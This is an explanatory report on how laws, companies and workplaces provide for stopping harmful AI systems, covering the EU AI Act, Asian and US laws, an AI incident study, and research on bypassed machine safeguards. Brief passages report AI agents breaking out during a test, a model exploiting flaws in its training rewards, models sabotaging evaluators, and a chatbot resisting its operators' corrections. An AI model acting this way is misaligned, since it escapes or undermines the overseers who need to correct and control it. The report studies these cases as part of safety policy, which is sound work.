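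If a system complies with every rule but is still dangerous, the European Commission's *Article 82* obliges the authority to require measures that remove the risk. Article 83 covers paperwork defects, such as a missing safety mark or technical documentation. If the provider does not fix them, the authority must restrict or ban the system, or have it recalled or withdrawn. The technical documentation has to cover the human oversight measures, so a provider that never documented its stop function could lose access to the market under Article 83.

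Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms build into their own products. The request is effectively binding because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it. A voluntary code of practice nominally goes a little further. Its signatories promise to restrict or withdraw a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but each signatory judges the risks of its own model.

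### Why no authority can press the stop

Article 14 gives the stop function to the people the deployer assigns to oversee the system. Authorities can only restrict the system's availability on the market or order the firm to act. Perez finds that none of the articles on authorities' powers mentions the stop function or lets an authority use it. A recall order can lead to the system being switched off, but someone who works for the firm does it.

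If software controlling a city's traffic signals begins to fail on a Friday evening, the operator's staff can stop it at once. The market surveillance authority would have to learn of the problem, evaluate the system and issue an order, which the operator would then have to carry out.

There are sound reasons for this arrangement. An official in another city cannot see what the signals are doing and may not know which condition is safe. A remote switch for officials would also be a target for attackers, and Perez himself warns that a system that obeys anyone who plausibly asks is easy to commandeer. Other industries work similarly. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it issued an order and the crews landed the planes. A more serious gap is that the Act does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped. Deployers inform providers, and providers inform distributors and authorities,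 but all of these messages could be sent while the system is still running somewhere.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment to the Act, moved some of this supervision to the Commission's AI Office. The Office alone now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, among other areas. The AI Office can inspect premises, impose daily penalties and order a firm to give it access to a system. Its powers over the system are those of a market surveillance authority, so it has no access to the stop either. A national authority that suspects a breach in the AI Office's area can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say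 whether it will.

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. The July 2026 breakout by OpenAI's agents happened during an internal test, so Article 14 would not have covered them even if it had already applied.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, dated 8 July, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. It set two new dates:

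- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and the management of critical infrastructure.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts.

The delay covers the stop function, the provider's duty to correct and the deployer's duty to suspend, but not the authorities' powers. *Article 79*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial online edition of the Act, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for those powers. Authorities can therefore already act under the general procedure, but until the new dates they cannot fault a provider under Article 14 for leaving out a stop function. Article 82 may also be hard to use, because it applies to high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk start on the same postponed dates.

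Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt. The Act will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after that date. According to the amendment's preamble, the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A private utility could buy a grid-control system in 2032 that lacks the required stop if the first unit went on sale in November 2027 and the design has stayed the same.

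AI providers update their products often, so many exemptions may not last long. But the rule also gives providers a reason to leave old designs alone, because adding a proper stop function could itself count as a significant change and bring the system under all the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Machinery will follow its own law instead, and the Commission must carry over into that law the parts of the AI Act listed in the amendment by 2 August 2028. The list includes the section with the stop function and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The maker of an AI-enabled press will thus have to provide a stop. But because the list leaves out Article 26, a factory's duty to suspend the press when it appears dangerous will have to come from workplace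 safety law rather than the AI Act.

The Commission can now relax the Act's requirements for medical devices and similar products, including the requirement for a stop function, and must specify the cases by 2 August 2027. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. Software that only improves performance or convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. For example, the Act could require a stop function for software that keeps lift doors from closing on passengers, but normally would not for software that sends lifts to busy floors to save time.

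### Laws in Asia and the United States

Korea, Vietnam and China have binding rules on stopping AI, but most American states with AI laws have none. The table compares eight laws, based on provisions that Perez collected.

| Law | Who may stop the system or order a stop | When | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency, by a request to the firm | Imminent harm to life or body | The system |
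| Korea, Framework Act on AI (in force January 2026) | The Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation finds a breach | The firm's provision of the system |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (in force March 2026) | Developers and providers; the responsible state agency | A serious incident | The system, or its sale |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The provider; regulators | Illegal content; refusal to correct it, or serious circumstances | The content; the service |
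| China, measures on human-like AI (in force July 2026) | The provider; regulators | A major security threat; refusal to correct a breach, or serious circumstances | The service |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Nobody | – | Nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act (2025) | Nobody | – | Nothing |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (2026) | Nobody | – | Nothing |

Korea's older act comes closest to a public emergency stop. A firm that receives a request must activate its "emergency shutdown" unless it has good cause to refuse. But the act does not require the firm to have such a function. The minister may only publish and recommend protective measures, so an agency could ask a firm to activate something it never built. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that a statute can create a duty and leave its operation to later rules, and this warning fits the Korean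 act well. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it belongs to every central agency and no particular institution is prepared to use it. Korea's newer act mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision on research funding.

Vietnam's law divides responsibility for stopping an AI system more clearly than any other national law in Perez's survey. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the state agency can require a suspension without waiting for them to fail to act. Vietnam also treats existing systems more strictly than the EU, where a private firm's old system might never have to comply. In Vietnam, existing systems have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, and the agency can suspend them in the meantime if it finds they risk serious harm.

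The Chinese measures mainly control content. Under the 2023 rules, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections. The 2026 rules cover services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. They require the provider to limit or stop the service when it discovers a major security threat, and to keep the records. Ending a service stops a chatbot from talking to its users, but it may do much less about an agentic system that has already placed orders or changed files elsewhere.

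California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither law authorises the office that receives the report to interrupt the model, although this is one of the situations in which a quick stop would matter most. New York's current version takes effect in January 2027.

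Colorado's act, which also takes effect in January 2027, focuses on individual decisions. A person who has suffered an adverse outcome can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". This is a sensible remedy for someone refused a loan, who wants a new decision and doesn't need the system shut down. But if the system makes the same mistake with thousands of applicants, each has to ask separately.

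At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models, and the AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill.

### How rare binding stops are

Of the forty AI governance instruments in the October 2026 version of Perez's survey, seven contain a binding stop requirement, and only three of those apply to a system in operation: the EU AI Act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law. The other four are Korea's newer act, the two Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law concerns the labelling of AI output rather than physical danger. It requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

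Binding stops are more common in general AI laws than the figure of seven in forty suggests. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately. Another twelve are international instruments, technical standards and company commitments, most of them non-binding. The other fifteen are national and regional instruments, and they include all seven with binding stops. The finding that only three laws apply to a running system depends less on how the instruments are counted, and it is more worrying.

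The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes and employment discrimination law. Texas, for example, can suspend the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not safe to operate, but Perez does not count that power. The survey excludes the rules on driver takeover and on kill functions in trading for the same reason. It therefore shows how little AI-specific law provides, but not how many AI products somebody has a legal duty or power to stop. A self-driving car may be under stricter stop rules than a general-purpose agent, although no AI law mentions such cars.

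Governments can also use laws written for other purposes to stop an AI system. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order was effective, but it was a poor substitute for a stop rule because the government published neither the directive nor its legal basis, and the restriction on foreign users also cut off Americans.

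### What company rules add

The leading AI developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. In the versions that Perez examined, they deal almost entirely with decisions taken before release:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in two of the three scenarios it sets out for the behaviour of competitors.
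- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) provides for withholding a model from release if the remaining risk is unacceptable.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability, until it has specified strong enough safeguards.

None of the three commits its company to stopping a model that is already running, or to building in the means to do so. The companies can still switch off models that run on their own servers, as Anthropic's withdrawal in June showed. But they have not published rules on when they will do this, who decides, or how they will handle tasks that agents have already begun. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer cannot switch off copies running on other people's computers.

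Two disclosures from August 2026 show how these commitments work in practice. OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued. Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back part of a model's training in February, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in its training rewards, and had frozen some training environments in April. It had announced neither measure at the time. Companies may halt work more often than outsiders know, and outsiders have little chance to judge whether a halt came early enough.

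Microsoft has gone further than the other three on interruption. Its Responsible AI Standard of 2022 requires developers to make sure the people overseeing a system can understand when and how to interrupt it. Developers must also describe how to turn features off and how long the change takes to reach every user. The first requirement applies only "when possible", and it depends on a means of interruption that the standard doesn't require anyone to build.

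## How often harmful AI systems are stopped, and why available stops go unused

The rules that require stopping an AI system are too few and too new to show what happens when one does harm. Perez instead drew his figure of about 80 percent of incidents without a stop from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms and near misses maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Often nobody had the means or the authority to stop the system, but in other cases it kept running even though somebody could have stopped it.

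### The incident study

Perez started with the 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 that were in the database in May 2026. He used 80 to develop his coding rules and applied them to the other 1,400. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified each incident from the same news reports. The classifications covered whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and, if nothing did, whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

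He fixed the coding rules before the models classified any of the 1,400 incidents. He registered his procedure for settling disagreements between the models after both had finished and he had looked at how they disagreed on 200 incidents, but before he settled the full set. This leaves him less room to steer the results, though more than if he had registered everything at the start.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its Tay chatbot in 2016 within a day of its first racist posts. Government agencies ordered 58 and courts 41, including a Brazilian court's halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped only 32.

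It is not always clear what counts as a stop. In 2016 a security robot hit a small child in a Silicon Valley shopping mall and resumed its patrol, and the mall docked its robots within days. Perez records no stop because the withdrawal came after the harm was done, but he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A few such cases would barely change a total of 972, but they show how much judgement the coding involved.

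Perez found that in 340 of the 972 incidents where the AI system was not stopped, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but unavailable, because nobody had the legal authority to carry it out or compel it (506 incidents) or because nobody had built the technology (126). He found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle.

His main example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts used its scores in bail and sentencing for years while critics documented its errors and racial bias. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the scores at sentencing, with cautions. The program would have been technically simple to switch off, but no institution was responsible for reviewing, suspending or withdrawing it. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 illustrates missing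 technology. The car was on Autopilot, and its cameras did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

The balance between law and technology reverses for physical harm and for agentic systems, as the breakdown of the 632 incidents shows.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By type of harm** | | | |
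| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By type of system** | | | |
| Non-agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Speed explains much of the reversal. A program that scores defendants runs for years on computers that somebody controls, so a person has time to switch it off, but it is unclear whether anyone has to. A car crash is over in seconds, and a regulator's authority over the car cannot prevent it if nothing on board detects the trailer. Vehicles and robots account for 23 of the 30 technical gaps among agentic systems, and software agents account for six.

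The physical category also includes 18 technical gaps involving chatbots and similar systems, mostly cases of self-harm or dangerous medical advice. In these cases the harm may build up over many conversations, and the missing technology is presumably a reliable way to recognise dangerous conversations.

Perez had not registered a prediction about this breakdown, and only 35 of the 632 incidents involve agentic systems, so the percentages for them are rough. Overall, though, 32 percent of incidents involving agentic systems ended in a stop, against 18 percent for non-agentic ones. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted a stop. A Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic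 into unrelated answers in 2025 despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

### Weaknesses in the data

A database of reported harms contains few successful stops because journalists rarely hear about a faulty system that an operator halts before it hurts anyone. The database accepts near misses but does not label them, so nobody can work out how many are missing. The 80 percent figure therefore describes publicised failures, half of them from 2024 or later, and cannot be used as the rate at which dangerous AI systems go unstopped.

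Agreement between the two models was modest. They gave the same answer on what stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, but on feasibility in only 60 percent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates, as "no stop" does here. This is a weaker explanation for the low kappa on feasibility, where the answers were more evenly spread.

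Many of the disagreements concerned operators who could have switched off their own systems but had no legal duty to do so. One model might classify that stop as available and the other as absent. The models split in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available but unused, so the figure of 340 is probably too high and the figure of 632 too low.

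The finding that most incidents had no stop is more reliable. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 83 percent had no stop. But two models can make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder and more serious cases on which they had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

The claim that most gaps were legal depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to classify deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because these cases mainly lacked a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. He also grants that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, so a reader might reasonably call the gap technical.

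Perez tested the rule by reversing the 78 cases in which he had used it to settle a disagreement between the models. The legal share fell from 80 percent to 77 or 68 percent, depending on which category the reversed cases moved to. But the models had also applied the rule, and both cited it in explaining 249 of the 506 legal gaps. Counting all 249 as technical would leave 257 legal gaps out of 632, or 41 percent, which is no longer a majority. That share is probably too low, since some of the 249 would probably count as legal without the rule. The finding about physical harm depends less on the rule, because deepfakes fall mainly into the other categories.

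Perez sorted incidents by type of harm and degree of autonomy, not by industry, so his results cannot show whether hospitals stop faulty systems more often than banks do. He also did not record whether anyone had bypassed a stop before the incident. A disconnected override and one that was never installed could look the same in a news report.

The 340 unused stops vary widely because Perez counts a stop as available if somebody could have pressed a switch or invoked a legal power. This definition groups a regulator that never used its authority to suspend a permit with an operator who watched a machine go wrong and did nothing. The regulator's inaction may have political or legal causes, but research on how people supervise machines better explains the operator's.

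### Why people leave a stop unused

Nobody used the stop in the fatal escalator accident at Davis station in February 2026, although many people were nearby. Braddish's *Escalator accident* describes surveillance video of more than a dozen commuters walking past the trapped man. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on, according to Perez, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that the victim's family and outside experts have since asked why the transit authority took so long to reach him.

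The passers-by had time to press the button, which required no password, expertise or permission. Indifference cannot fully explain why they didn't, because two people did try to help. They may not have known there was a button, or may not have thought of it. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that in the July accident on the same escalator, the rider just ahead of the trapped woman pressed the stop button, and the trapped woman was left with a hand injury. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach an escalator, so that they don't have to search for one in an emergency.

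Trained professionals leave stops unused too. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up late in its approach, the pilots are supposed to abandon the landing and go around. They do so in only about 3 percent of such approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project that Perez cites. These pilots know the rule and can act on it without anyone's permission. Most have probably continued such an approach before and landed safely, so they may have learned from experience that the rule is stricter than necessary.

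Sometimes there is too little time to act. Perez gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent that sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Time also runs short when a person has stopped paying attention, as the operator of Uber's car in Tempe had before the crash. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the task of monitoring, which they do badly, and *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) restates her point. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her argument to AI agents. The more capable a system becomes, the less often a person has to step in, and the less practice that person has when a rare emergency calls for skill.

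#### Over-trust

A person watching an automated system may still defer to it because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment on simulated flight, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people with an automated aid cross-checked less and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. Medical training does not remove the effect. In a 2020 experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

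In a more recent randomised experiment, summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort and when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Labelling data is low-stakes work, and a doctor or a plant operator might take more trouble to correct errors. But many workplaces make disagreement laborious. A caseworker may need only one click to accept an algorithm's decision but have to write a justification to reject it.

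Over-trust can also help a system that is working against its supervisors. In 2024 sabotage exercises that Perez cites, AI models undermined the people meant to catch them, and the evaluators' inattention and trust contributed as much as the models' skill.

People can also err in the opposite direction, overruling a machine that is right because of algorithm aversion. A high rate of overruling therefore doesn't prove that supervision is good. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that the size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. A result from one workplace may not hold in another.

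#### Alarm fatigue

People who see frequent false warnings learn to dismiss warnings in general. The best-known figures come from software that alerts doctors to possible dangers in a prescription, such as an interaction between two drugs. In medicine, to "override" an alert means to dismiss it and prescribe anyway. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts.

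Those rates include appropriate overrides as well as mistaken ones. Karen Nanji and colleagues examined more than 150,000 alerts in outpatient care and reported in 2014 that clinicians had overridden just over half of them. The researchers judged just over half of those overrides appropriate. When so many alerts deserve to be dismissed, the others are easy to miss. Staff at DuPont's La Porte plant made a similar mistake in 2014, when they took the alarms that preceded four deaths for a familiar nuisance.

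AI agents could cause the same problem in offices. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists fatigue from tedious oversight and overload from long, complex outputs among the failures that designers need to prevent. An employee who must approve every file an agent opens will probably approve most requests without reading them, including any that should be denied.

#### Lack of authority and fear of blame

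Some people who see the danger have no right to stop the system. Outside California's refineries, American workers generally have only a narrower right, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1980, to refuse work they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. When one worker refuses to work near a machine, it can still keep running near others.

Some employees have the authority to stop an AI system but may be penalized for using it. A stop immediately reduces output or delays passengers, while nobody sees the accident it prevented. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore lists authority among the conditions for real oversight, and defines it as an employee's ability to overrule the system without harming a career that depends on throughput targets. A claims handler with a daily quota has a reason to agree with the software even if no manager has discouraged disagreement.

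The law can add to the hesitation. An alarm handle on London trains in 1933 carried the warning "PENALTY £5 for improper use", and passengers can still be fined for activating an emergency system without reasonable cause. Railways have reason to penalize misuse. One British operator recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. But a passenger who smells something odd and reads the warning has to decide whether the smell is a reasonable cause. Perez gives no measure of how many honest passengers the penalty deters.

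### Green's case against human-oversight rules

A law that relies on people to stop harmful AI systems may do harm if people so often fail to stop them. Ben Green argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 such policies. He contends that people cannot perform the checks these policies require, and that the policies still make flawed algorithms acceptable.

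Suppose legislators worry that a program for detecting benefit fraud is inaccurate, so they approve it on condition that a caseworker reviews each accusation. If the caseworker seldom spots an error, the legislators' objection has been met but the program is as inaccurate as before. When it accuses an innocent family, the agency can blame the caseworker who signed the letter. Green concludes that oversight rules give a false sense of security and let agencies avoid accountability. He wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they may rely on it.

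His argument is persuasive for decisions like these, in which the reviewer sees a score and a file and has no obvious sign that anything is wrong. It is weaker for an emergency stop against a visible hazard, since a worker can see that a robot has pinned a colleague without understanding the robot's software. Poor oversight can also be better than none. A reviewer who catches one error in ten still helps someone, as long as the agency does not use the review as an excuse to ignore the other nine.

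The EU AI Act partly addresses Green's objection. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires deployers to choose suitable overseers. Neither article requires deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch, so a firm could formally meet both duties even if its overseers approved everything.

### What makes people readier to overrule a machine

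The best-studied remedy for over-trust is to make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in 2021 and found that they reduced over-reliance. People who see the software's answer first tend to look for reasons to accept it, but someone who has already written down a diagnosis notices when the software's answer is different. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends the same approach for agents, and adds that the recorded decisions leave an audit trail. A firm could use that trail to check whether its staff ever disagree with the system.

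Deciding first suits work that comes in separate cases, such as diagnoses or loan applications. It offers little to someone supervising a moving machine or an agent that takes hundreds of small steps, for whom an early warning may be more useful. In a 2026 study by Dhodapkar and Pishori that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95 percent of an AI agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Whether that gives a person time to act depends on the agent's speed, because an agent can take four steps in a few seconds. The monitor could pause the agent until someone has checked the warning, but every false alarm would interrupt the work.

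Training can address over-trust more directly if overseers practise on cases in which the system is known to be wrong, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes. It also suggests requiring a written reason for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing, which would remove the extra effort that discouraged corrections in the labelling experiment. A firm would also have to limit each overseer's workload, or the written reasons would soon become stock phrases.

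People who use a stop also need to know that it has worked. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that the driver had received it. It happened again in 2023 at Clapham Common, where about 100 passengers left the train by themselves.

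Users' preferences may be a bigger obstacle to these remedies than any technical difficulty. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites a finding by Buçinca and colleagues that people preferred and trusted the designs that did less to curb their over-reliance. A hospital that asks its doctors which version of a diagnostic tool they like best could easily buy the one that helps them catch fewer of the software's mistakes, and the company that sells it has little reason to object.

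## How commercial pressure gets overrides disabled or weakened

People who disconnect a safeguard do so deliberately, usually because it slows the work down, whereas someone who leaves a stop unused may not have noticed the danger. The best evidence on how often people disconnect safeguards comes from Germany, where statutory accident insurers inspect factories and pay for workplace injuries.

### Bypassed guards on industrial machines

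In 2004 the insurers asked 940 people, mostly connected with metalworking firms, how many protective devices on machines were bypassed. About 65 percent of them were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other employees and managers on training courses. On average, they estimated that 14 percent of devices were bypassed permanently and 23 percent temporarily, or 37 percent in all (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, 2006).

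Some later accounts reverse the two figures. The insurers' federation, HVBG, also announced that at least 37 percent of machines were affected, although the question was about devices. One machine can have several devices, so the share of machines affected may differ from the share of devices. Individual estimates varied widely, and the firms' own safety specialists put the total lower, at 32 percent.

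HVBG's successor, the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* estimates that 27.2 percent of machines have bypassed safeguards, 17.2 percent temporarily and 10 percent permanently. This does not establish a fall from 37 percent, because the new survey counted machines instead of devices and covered all industries. In wood and metal firms alone, the new figure was 39.6 percent. DGUV also recruited respondents through trade fairs and social media, which may have attracted people who already saw bypassing as a problem. Even so, 57 percent of respondents thought bypassing had become less common over the previous ten years.

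German accident statistics do not record whether someone had bypassed a safeguard, so the number of resulting injuries is uncertain. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 a year, some of them fatal.

The first study also examined 202 machines where inspectors had found a bypassed device or employees had pointed one out. Most were fairly modern, with 58 percent built in 1995 or later. A common method was to unscrew the metal tongue that a guard door pushes into its switch and leave it in the switch, so that the machine ran as if the door were closed. A bypass took twelve minutes on average, and about three quarters required no specially made or purchased tool. Staff could quickly undo about 90 percent of the bypasses, so a firm that knew an inspector was coming could have the guards working again in time.

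Saving time was the main motive. Of the reasons that the 940 respondents gave for bypassing, 43 percent concerned faster work, pressure to perform or higher output. On the 202 machines, 83 percent of operators saw a benefit for the firm in bypassing. Firms tolerated the bypass in almost 60 percent of cases and expected it in 14 percent. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to bypass the device, and ten machines had arrived with the means to do so, such as a code or a key. Some of these answers are second-hand, because inspectors completed most of the questionnaires after their visits and sometimes had to answer for the operators.

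Managers' attitudes appear to matter a great deal. In the newer survey, half the respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a bypass. Where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that it affected 33 percent of machines, compared with 22.9 percent elsewhere, and they were twice as likely to report an accident caused by it (36.8 against 17.9 percent). Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, describes the link between tolerance, bypassing and accidents as statistically significant. Part of this link may arise because safety officers who know what managers tolerate also know about more bypasses and accidents.

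### Scoring a machine's incentive to bypass

If workers bypass a guard because it gets in their way, an engineer can look for the problem before anyone is hurt. The DGUV's research institute developed a method for this, which is now part of DIN EN ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks for guards. DGUV's *MaSeM*, a free web application, takes the user through it:

1. List the machine's operating modes and protective devices.
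2. List every task that somebody performs inside the area each device protects. This includes rare tasks, such as clearing a jam.
3. For each task, identify what a worker would gain by bypassing the device, such as faster output or a better view.
4. Rate the size of each gain. The application then calculates the incentive to bypass that device.

Tomei (2012), in *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, suggests eleven questions for the third step. The questions cover whether bypassing a protective device would make the job easier or faster, increase the machine's capacity or precision, let the worker see or hear better, reduce effort or walking, allow freer movement, improve the flow of material or avoid interruptions. Tomei recommends scoring each answer and also checking the total, because many small advantages can add up to a strong incentive.

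In an invented example, each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a designer must act if any answer scores 3 or the total exceeds 8. If a worker who straightens boxes in a packaging machine would gain only slightly on nine of the questions, scoring 1 on each, the designer would have to act because the total is 9, even though no single answer scores 3.

*Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool* (Haghighi, 2020) extended the method to machines already in use. The tool lists 72 possible incentives to bypass a safeguard, including poor supervision and the belief that a guard is unnecessary, and rates the probability of bypassing for each task on a four-level scale. Safety practitioners tried it on 18 machines in four Quebec firms. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* reports the results by task. At one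 firm, the probability of bypassing the single interlocked enclosure around a conveyor was high for clearing jams but moderate for weekly cleaning. At another, workers could monitor a machine from outside its enclosure, so they had no incentive to bypass it and the probability was low.

Five practitioners in the trial reported an average satisfaction of 82 percent with the tool. That makes the tool plausible, but it does not show that a high score from the tool predicts actual bypassing. The tool's scores also depend on who does the rating. A safety officer who has never cleared the jam may underestimate how annoying the guard is, so the researchers encouraged the firms to involve operators.

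*Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022), an article published with German insurers, concludes from this approach that companies should consider a machine unsafe, and must not operate it, if workers have a high incentive to bypass its safeguards. On this view, a manufacturer cannot excuse a badly designed guard by blaming the worker who removed it. Some incentive will often remain, however, and the 2025 edition of the standard also describes ways to make bypassing harder, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company.

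### When bypassing pays

A simple model explains why firms under the same law may treat their safeguards differently. For a firm that considers only its own finances, bypassing pays when

yearly gain > chance of detection × penalty + harm to the firm.

The gain is the value of faster work and fewer stoppages. The chance of detection is the probability that an authority finds and penalises the bypass in a given year. The harm is what accidents cost the firm itself in an average year, such as through damaged equipment and lost production.

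Suppose bypassing an override gains a firm 200,000 euros a year, the fine is 3 million euros, and the expected harm to the firm is 50,000 euros. These figures are invented.

| Chance of detection per year | Expected fine | Harm to the firm | Total expected cost | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €60,000 | €50,000 | €110,000 | Gains €90,000 |
| 5% | €150,000 | €50,000 | €200,000 | Breaks even |
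| 10% | €300,000 | €50,000 | €350,000 | Loses €150,000 |

Two factories with the same machine and the same maximum fine could behave differently because one gets more inspections. The chance of being caught also varies across industries. Airline staff must report disabled warning systems, while factories usually don't have to report disabled interlocks, so an airline that flies with a disabled system is more likely to be caught. Even if the fines were identical, the factory would probably have more to gain from breaking the rule.

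Better engineering can make bypassing unprofitable without any change in enforcement. Suppose 150,000 of the 200,000 euros gained by bypassing come from avoiding false stops, where the safeguard halts the machine although nobody is in danger. If a better sensor eliminates two thirds of these stops, the gain falls to 100,000 euros. That is less than the expected cost of 110,000 euros, so bypassing no longer pays even at a 2 percent chance of detection.

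Enforcement also affects whether the firm will buy such a sensor, which saves it 100,000 euros a year in lost production. At a 2 percent chance of detection, the firm can gain 90,000 euros by bypassing, so the sensor is worth at most 10,000 euros a year. At 10 percent, bypassing loses money, and the firm would pay up to 100,000 euros for the sensor. Strict enforcement therefore creates demand for safeguards that interfere less with the work.

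One example of the engineering solution comes from an Audi factory in Neckarsulm. The factory's safety officer told Apfeld and colleagues that workers had used a dummy plug to bypass the guard behind manually operated presses so they could clear scrap without interrupting production. Newer automated presses run more reliably and have made the bypass unnecessary.

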